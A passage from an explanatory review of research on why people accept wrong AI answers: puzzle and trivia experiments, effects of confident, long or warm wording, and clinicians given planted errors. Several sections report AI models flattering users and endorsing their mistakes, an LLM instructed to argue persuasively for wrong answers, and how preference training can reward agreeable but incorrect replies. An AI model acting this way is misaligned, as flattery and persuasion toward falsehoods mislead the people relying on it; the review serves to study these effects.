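In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the deadline reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But the deadline did not make people consult the chatbot more often (49.9% of puzzles with the deadline, 53.9% without) or follow more of its wrong answers (72.3% with the deadline, 74.6% without).

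The deadline did make it harder to recover from a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data from all three studies, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and then solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without the pressure. More of them rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

A right answer from the chatbot more than made up for the deadline. People who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles under time pressure when it was right, but 12.1% when it was wrong. (They had chosen to use it, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.)

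In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and also followed slightly more of its right ones. On the puzzles where participants consulted the chatbot, d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, was about 1.2 in this group and 0.3 in the other.

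Wrong advice still did harm. Rewarded participants also did much better than unrewarded ones without the chatbot, so the fairest comparison is with what each group could do alone. With a chatbot set to be wrong, rewarded participants scored 18.7 points below that level, compared with 11.7 points for the group without rewards. Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the larger drop may be chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback closed the gap.

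The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The money gave people a reason to think harder, while the feedback also taught them that the chatbot was often wrong.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to find out whether people would rather not answer, which the puzzle studies did not measure. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

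The questions asked about details that online text rarely mentions, so that the LLM used in the studies, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. In Study 1a, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% when they could consult it. Study 1b used stored answers because the live system had failed to respond to about one request in ten. In that study, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% when they could consult it.

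Studies 2 to 4 added conditions with money at stake, in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | No AI | AI | No AI, with stakes | AI, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Declined, Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Declined, Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
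| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have displaced some correct answers. Only Study 2 measured their confidence. On a 100-point scale, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 without stakes and from 37.7 to 73.5 with stakes.

Stakes made people more careful with the AI. In Study 2, they consulted it on fewer of the six questions, with the average falling from 5.44 to 4.93. In Study 3, which included a reminder of the stakes before every question, the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53. People also got more answers right when there were stakes.

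Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline questions more often, and that having the AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, for example, stakes raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without the AI and 6 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stakes therefore had some effect on people with the AI, but these people still declined far less often than those without it.

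In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically with each question, whereas in Study 3 people had to ask for it. The results were similar. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, so the comparison is not strict, but the effect evidently does not depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

Some of the stored answers were correct under the researchers' marking scheme. One of the three answers for the turtle's colour in the film *Momo* was green, which the researchers accepted, and one for the *Beckham* uniform was white with blue trim, when "white" was acceptable. Someone who copied every answer could therefore have scored about 11%. Without stakes, people with the AI scored between 7% and 11%, roughly what copying would produce.

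### Saving effort

The simplest explanation is that copying an answer takes less effort than thinking it through. Shaw and Nave found some support for this. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking, and people who did well on a short intelligence test, were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the log study by Liu and colleagues, the high over-reliers often pasted whole paragraphs, which also fits this explanation.

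But a wish to save effort doesn't explain the film experiments well. Leaving the box blank would have been easiest, yet people who had to click to see the AI's answer did so for nearly every question and then typed an answer of their own. The deadline in Shaw and Nave's second study didn't increase use of the chatbot, although asking a chatbot also takes time. Trust in AI was a stronger predictor of following wrong answers than enjoyment of thinking or intelligence. Some people may not have checked because they saw no need to.

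### Anchoring on the answer one sees

In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. People anchored on a number they knew was irrelevant.

An AI's answer could also act as an anchor, and a stronger one because it is relevant. But participants in the puzzle studies mostly gave the chatbot's own answer, which looks more like adoption than anchoring, because an anchored person's answer moves closer to the anchor without matching it exactly.

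Anchoring on the first answer seen should also matter less to someone who has already answered. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an LLM secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer, and answered again. The researchers warned them that the adviser might be wrong.

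In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The LLM always argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of those who had a conversation with it switched. So some people will accept a wrong answer even after reaching the right one themselves. Anchoring may still add to the effect, but none of these experiments randomly varied whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer, so they can't show how much.

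### Mistaking fluent text for knowledge

Experiment 3 also tested how much the LLM's text mattered. Some participants had no conversation and saw only one line giving the LLM's answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

The conversation made the LLM more persuasive, but the cause could have been its fluency, its arguments or its replies to people's doubts. Confident wording and flattery, discussed in the next section, may also play a part. The arguments carried some real information. On the first four questions, when participants got no feedback, the LLM persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With the single line, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

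In the first two experiments, however, participants were unsure about the fifth question, and on that question the LLM was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants knew too little about those questions to spot a false argument. This is worrying because people usually ask chatbots about things they don't know.

People may also mistake an AI's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues compare their confidence results with a 2015 finding by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil that searching the internet makes people overrate how well they can explain things. But Marcoccia's team asked participants how confident they were in their answers, not how much they knew, so someone who just trusted the AI would also have given a high rating.

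### Attention after a run of correct answers

The classic evidence for complacency comes from a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. People monitored an automated system that handled engine faults while doing two other tasks by hand. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between high and low.

Jones and colleagues came close to testing this with LLMs. In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the LLM had been right four times in a row, 96% of participants accepted a false answer from it on the fifth question. When it had been right twice and wrong twice, 71% did. These figures come from only 24 and 21 people, who were unsure of their answers to begin with, but Experiment 3 found a similar pattern with confident participants.

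| False answers accepted on the fifth question, Experiment 3 | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Single line, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Single line, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The LLM's good record mattered only when participants knew about it, since the differences in the rows without feedback are within chance. This suggests that participants judged the LLM by its record rather than merely relaxing as the session went on. Five conversations of about a minute each are also too few for attention to decline as it might over months at work. A direct test of complacency would have to measure whether people read or check less as correct answers accumulate.

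### Wrong guesses about what a system is good at

People can also misjudge a source while paying full attention. In Experiment 2, Jones and colleagues gave participants no feedback and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how often the adviser had been wrong. The average rating was 4.0 both for an LLM that had been wrong on half of the first four questions and for one that had been wrong on all four.

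The film questions in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues show why such mistakes are easy to make. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered them correctly, although all three missed the hardest one. Participants who had previously asked another chatbot about films might reasonably have expected good answers. They could not have known that the study's chatbot was weaker, because they never saw its name.

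Even people who suspect that a system is wrong may not know why. In Experiment 1, participants realised that the LLM with the worst record was often wrong, but they thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations. Someone who thinks the errors are honest mistakes may keep trusting the system on other subjects.

### Shared responsibility

A person who knows that someone else will check an output has less reason to check it herself. If two people each leave the checking to the other, nobody checks. In Skitka's flight experiments, two-person crews made no fewer errors than people working alone. The crew members may have relied on each other, or both may have trusted the same aid.

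Evidence about accountability is more direct. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, in which people followed fewer wrong recommendations when they were accountable for their accuracy. They see a parallel in their own finding that people consulted the AI less when money was at stake. But losing 10 cents is different from having to explain a mistake to a manager, and none of the chatbot experiments described here gave participants a colleague to share the checking with. For LLMs, this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

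### If people had known the error rate

Participants didn't know how often the AI was wrong, so following it may have been sensible. This is a strong objection to the puzzle studies. The chatbot was right about half the time, while people without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles in Study 1. Someone who couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have lost nothing on average by always following it. People with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the chatbot in both versions of Study 2 and in the Study 3 group without rewards. Only the group with rewards and feedback did about as well without it.

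The objection also applies to the film studies. With equal gains and losses of 10 cents, answering pays only if the chance of being correct is above 50%. People with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 when money was at stake, so they were right to answer given what they believed, but they were too confident. By the payment rule, the average person with the AI in Study 3 lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it.

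Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people learn how reliable the adviser is. In Experiment 3, when an LLM had always been wrong, feedback reduced acceptance of its false answer from 48% to 21%. So people do use information about reliability, but they don't always use it fully. In Experiment 1, where participants were unsure about the fifth question, 61% still sided with an LLM they had seen get all four earlier questions wrong.

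These results partly support the objection. Much of the acceptance occurred because people did not know the error rate, so it was uninformed in the sense defined earlier, even where it was reasonable.

### Artificial error rates

People rarely use a chatbot that is wrong half the time, let alone nearly always, so the experiments can't predict how many wrong answers people accept in daily life. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls his studies "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

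Experiments in which the LLM often makes errors may overstate how often people are misled but understate how readily they accept any one error. Jones and colleagues found that participants accepted more false answers after seeing only correct answers from the LLM.

The system's behaviour was artificial too, because Jones and colleagues instructed their LLM to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. An ordinary chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake might defend it less skilfully, or withdraw it when the user objects. But in the other two sets of experiments, people accepted most of the wrong answers even though these came with only brief explanations.

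### A human adviser or a search engine

People might accept wrong answers from any adviser, human or AI. In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. The 263 people who received advice were not told whether it came from a person or GPT-5, and they got feedback after every question.

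Participants' final answers matched the LLM's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including cases where they had agreed from the start. On the first question, before the adviser had a track record, 83% of those who disagreed with the LLM switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with the human.

Human advice also had a large effect, but the LLM's advice had a larger one. The comparison was somewhat unfair to people, because the human advisers had no special knowledge, often had to argue against their own first answer, and wrote messages about a quarter as long as the LLM's. A physics teacher might have done much better.

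Marcoccia and colleagues argue that a chatbot is riskier than a search engine because it gives a single decisive answer, while a search may turn up conflicting sources that make people pause. They did not test this. In experiments published in 2025, Sofia Spatharioti, David Rothschild and colleagues randomly assigned people to research products with either an LLM-based search tool or a traditional search engine. People with the LLM tool finished faster and decided about as accurately when its information was reliable, but they over-relied on it when it was wrong.

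### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older research seems to contradict these findings. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether a statistical model or a person should forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. The participants' bonuses depended on these forecasts. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

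In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people moved their estimates further towards numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The advice was the same in both cases, and the tasks included guessing a man's weight from a photograph. This effect, called algorithm appreciation, was weaker among experts and when people had to choose between the algorithm's judgement and their own.

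The two results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes, while Logg's knew nothing about the algorithm's record. Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues is consistent with both. People accepted the LLM's advice readily at first. On the fifth question, the LLM persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right every time, but only 55% if it had been wrong twice. For human advisers, the same two mistakes made little difference (51% without them, 45% with them). Errors therefore reduced the LLM's influence much more than a human adviser's, as algorithm aversion predicts, but did not reduce it below the human adviser's.

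About half of the participants with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, but unlike in Logg's experiment, this belief made no measurable difference to whether they accepted the advice. The LLM's advantage seems to have come more from what it wrote than from people's belief that it was a machine.

Whether people become averse to an AI depends largely on whether they see its errors. A wrong weather forecast is obvious by the next day. The harm from poor career advice may take years to show, and even then people can't be sure that the advice caused it.

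## How the AI's way of answering affects acceptance

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people respond more to what an LLM writes than to the fact that a machine wrote it. To find out which features of the text matter, researchers vary one feature, such as confident wording, length or warmth, and keep the answer the same. Agreement with the user is harder to isolate, because an answer that agrees with a mistaken user is itself mistaken.

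### What readers can tell from the text

When an LLM answers a question, it also computes a probability for that answer, which users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with readers' estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read answers to 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' probabilities were low, so only 50–63% of the answers were right.

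The first 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues checked two things. One was calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy:

calibration error = average distance between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right

To measure calibration error, the study sorted answers into bands by confidence and gave more weight to bands with more answers. If readers gave 100 answers about a 90% chance of being right and 55 were right, the error for that band is 35 points. Readers' estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' probabilities. On the exam questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the LLM's accuracy.

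The other was discrimination, which Lee and See would call resolution. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

| | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
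| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, and very little of it reached the reader.

Most participants knew too little about the subjects to judge the answers themselves. A specialist would probably have found more clues in the text. On the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer, and they chose the LLM's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions.

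### Confident and hedged wording

Another 179 participants read answers in nine versions, combining three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure") with three lengths. Each step down in stated confidence lowered readers' estimates, regardless of which model supplied the answer.

Telling GPT-3.5 to change its wording sometimes changed its reasoning too. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer but added that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some readers may have reacted to bad reasoning like this and not just to the hedge.

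Steyvers and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the wording had matched the model's probability, using only the ratings where it already did. Both gaps between readers and models narrowed. Nobody used a system that worked this way, so the calculation can't show whether people would still pay attention to the hedges after seeing them for a month.

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported a similar effect of hedging in an experiment where 404 people answered medical questions. When a fictional AI search engine began its answers with "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

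Hedging helps most when an LLM hedges mainly on its wrong answers. Suppose that 80 of its 100 answers are right, and that readers accept 90% of its plain answers and 50% of its hedged ones.

| Answers with a hedge | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| All | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 15 wrong ones and 10 right ones | 68 | 12 | 15% |

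When an LLM hedges everything, readers become more cautious but no better at choosing which answers to accept, so they avoid 8 wrong answers but lose 32 right ones. When it hedges selectively, they avoid 6 wrong answers and lose only 4 right ones.

### Strong wording in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how people act when they see confident wording. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. For each of 60 hard geography questions, participants saw only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They never saw the answer, so its correctness could not influence them. Each participant did half the task in English.

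Across the four languages, people relied on strongly worded replies 65.42% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 54.54% in French to 78.91% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues combined these rates with the models' error rates to estimate risk:

over-reliance risk = chance that a strongly worded reply is wrong × chance that a person relies on strong wording

For GPT-4o in English, the risk is 11.26% × 66.34% = 7.47%, which means about one strongly worded reply in 13 would be wrong and people would still rely on it. In Japanese, GPT-4o's risk was 11.72%. The smaller of the two Llama 3.1 models tested had a risk of 25.20% in English. All three models are more than two years old, as the GPT-4o version dates from May 2024 and the Llama models from July 2024. If newer models make fewer confident errors, the risk will be lower even if people's behavior doesn't change.

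The formula's error rates and reliance rates come from different tasks. The error rates come from exam questions, for which the researchers told the models to include a phrase expressing confidence or doubt. The reliance rates come from geography questions with the answers hidden. People who could see the answers might sometimes recognise a wrong one.

The measure also leaves out how often a model uses strong wording. In English, GPT-4o used it in 42% of its replies, so confident errors that people relied on would make up about 3% of all replies. In Japanese, it hedged most of its replies, so the higher Japanese figure doesn't show that Japanese speakers would accept more errors overall. The hedges don't necessarily protect them, though, because participants relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English.

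Strong wording was also a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, and the Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used.

Rathi and colleagues also found that people relied on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", even more than on strongly worded ones. LLMs rarely express how confident they are unless prompted to, so their replies are usually plain. People can therefore rely on a chatbot's answer as heavily as if it had been expressed with certainty.

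### Longer answers

When Steyvers and colleagues tested the nine versions, readers were also more confident in the long explanations than in the short ones, and least confident in the bare answers. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The bare answers gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words.

Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference between the two.

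In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, by contrast, the LLM was sometimes more persuasive when it was right. Their participants had already worked out their own answers and could argue back, whereas Steyvers's readers had done neither when they read each explanation. More text may help people who know enough to test it but only reassure those who don't. Neither experiment compared these two groups directly.

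### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an LLM's tendency to agree with users excessively or flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points.

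The technology news site The Decoder describes one of these posts, from someone who had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an LLM over eight turns. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

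| | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair things | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The AI's replies also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

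These experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. That experiment shows that the LLM's position influenced people, but not how often it misled them.

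In the second experiment, all participants read the same reply, but half believed a person had written it and half believed an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. A label that makes people more sceptical of a source may therefore do little to reduce its influence on them.

People can also mistake flattery for impartiality. Participants often described the agreeable LLM as "objective" or "honest", and those who thought the adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its approval. Paying more attention to the conflict itself would not have corrected this misunderstanding of the source.

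### Warmth and a human-like manner

The first of these experiments also compared two styles of reply that gave the same verdict, one warm and informal, the other neutral and machine-like. Style made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to apologise. Warmth may matter more over months of conversation than in a single imagined exchange. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest in their review that emotional attachment to a chatbot could increase reliance on it, but they note that this still needs research.

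Warmth can also affect whether the answer is right. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite a chatbot's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models (GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Mistral model and a Qwen model) on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

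| Type of question | Rise in error rate after training for warmth |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.43 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The rise was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

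To check the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. They also adjusted for length, because the warm replies were shorter and longer replies tended to be slightly more accurate, but this reduced the average rise only to 6.99 points. Warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

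Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured the models' errors and did not test whether anyone accepted them. Their results still matter for acceptance because the models' agreement with users' wrong answers became more common, and a user who already believes an answer needs no persuading to accept it. RAIR and RSR would also leave out these cases, since they count only disagreements between the user and the AI.

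### How ratings can train an LLM to agree

One explanation for sycophancy starts with a common method of training LLMs:

1. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second system, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each reply a score.
3. They adjust the LLM so that its replies score higher.

In the usual version of the method, the difference between two scores gives the chance that raters will prefer one reply to the other:

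chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two replies differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 60% of the time. Agreement then adds about 0.4 points to a reply's score, measured in log-odds. If raters recognise the correct one of two otherwise equal replies only 55% of the time, correctness adds about 0.2 points. Assuming these points add up, an agreeable wrong reply will score about 0.2 points higher than a correct reply that disagrees.

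Raters would prefer the wrong reply only about 55% of the time, but an LLM trained hard to get the highest score could learn to give it nearly every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change the LLM, partly to keep it from exploiting such biases.

There is good evidence that people prefer endorsing or confident replies. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones. They were not professional raters, but the preference appeared in all three experiments. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that people's choices in training data were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

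Direct evidence also supports the second step. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that replies matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred in such comparisons. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

The claim that this process made today's chatbots sycophantic is mostly an inference. Cheng and colleagues think it has "likely already shifted" the models' behaviour, but they did not train any models to test this. The clearest evidence from a commercial product is OpenAI's account of a single update, which was not a controlled test. OpenAI withdrew the update, to GPT-4o, in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The company said afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed.

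Ratings may not be the only reason LLMs agree with false beliefs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained their warm models without ratings, yet those models agreed with more false beliefs. People often soften the truth to be kind, and an LLM that learns to imitate kind writing may learn to do the same.

Developers also have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy. Participants in Cheng's experiments were 13% more willing to return to the LLM that had endorsed them.

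### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a public document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but that changes if they have said they want to improve.

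This rule allows sensible deference, but it is hard to apply during a conversation because the user may leave out relevant facts. For example, a student who copies a proof she can't follow may never mention that she has an exam next month.

Claude's constitution requires calibration as part of honesty, as thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A calibrated speaker sounds only as sure as the evidence allows. Askell and colleagues also reject help that hedges everything, which is consistent with the calculation about hedging above. Claude may object if a user wants a bug fixed in a way it considers wrong, but it should then respect the user's judgement and try to fix it their way.

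OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the formal framework for how its models should behave. The February 2025 version included the rules "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The second was a guideline, the kind of rule that context can most easily override. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted its models to act as a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas rather than a source of praise. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

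These documents describe what the companies intend, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution says. Both companies have assessed their own models. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives OpenAI's early results on how well its models followed the February 2025 version. A separate set of notes, titled *Claude's Constitution*, describes Anthropic's evaluation, which is called Constitutional Adherence.

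Cheng and colleagues' comparison of 11 models, which appeared in March 2026, is independent of the AI companies. Even the least sycophantic model endorsed users far more often than people did. But the comparison covered models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which date from 2024, so it is weak evidence about whether the newest models follow the current rules.

Outsiders could test whether a new model follows the rules against sycophancy. They could ask it the same questions with and without the user stating a false belief, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did, and compare the error rates. The rule on dependence would take longer to test, because researchers would have to return to users weeks later, show them what they had handed over to the chatbot, and ask whether they were still content to have done so.

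## What happens in clinics, courts, offices and coding tools

Most participants in the chatbot experiments were volunteers answering questions unrelated to their work. Professionals know more, and their mistakes affect patients and clients, so they might check more carefully. But they also see the same kind of output hundreds of times, often on a deadline. Some researchers have tested whether professionals catch planted errors. Others have used records from courts, public offices and software companies, which show what people did at work but rarely which outputs were wrong.

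### Doctors who get wrong advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

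| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced misread more than half the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment shows that advice can lead specialists away from a correct reading, but not how often this happens in hospitals, because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI and 30% of the later ones were wrong. Nobody rated the scans without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions raising scores.

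*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

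| Average score | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. Reasoning scores fell by about 28 points on the three cases where researchers planted errors, assuming the scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on those three.

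Because the researchers assigned the errors at random, the trial is good evidence that the errors caused the drop. It doesn't show that doctors would do better without ChatGPT, since both groups had it. Nor does it show that the course was useless, since there was no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse still. (The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.)

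### Doctors who ignore good advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting AI advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) combines four Italian-led studies with about 15,000 decisions. In each study, clinicians diagnosed a case, saw an AI's advice and then diagnosed the case again.

Campagner and colleagues measured automation bias by comparing two outcomes among clinicians who were right at first and then saw wrong advice:

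automation bias = odds that a decision was a switch to wrong advice ÷ odds that it was a refusal of wrong advice

Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice 10 times and kept a right answer despite wrong advice 50 times. The odds are 10 to 990 and 50 to 950, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.19. A value above 1 would mean that clinicians followed the wrong advice more often than they resisted it. A second measure, self-anchoring bias, is the same ratio for clinicians who were wrong at first and saw right advice. A value above 1 for this measure means that they kept their wrong answer more often than they accepted the advice.

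| Study | Clinicians | Final answers matching the AI | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 274 | 81% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| X-ray | 7 | 72% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI | 12 | 71% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| All | 314 | 79% | 0.19 | 2.00 |

(The paper gives a total of 330 clinicians, but the groups it describes add up to 314.)

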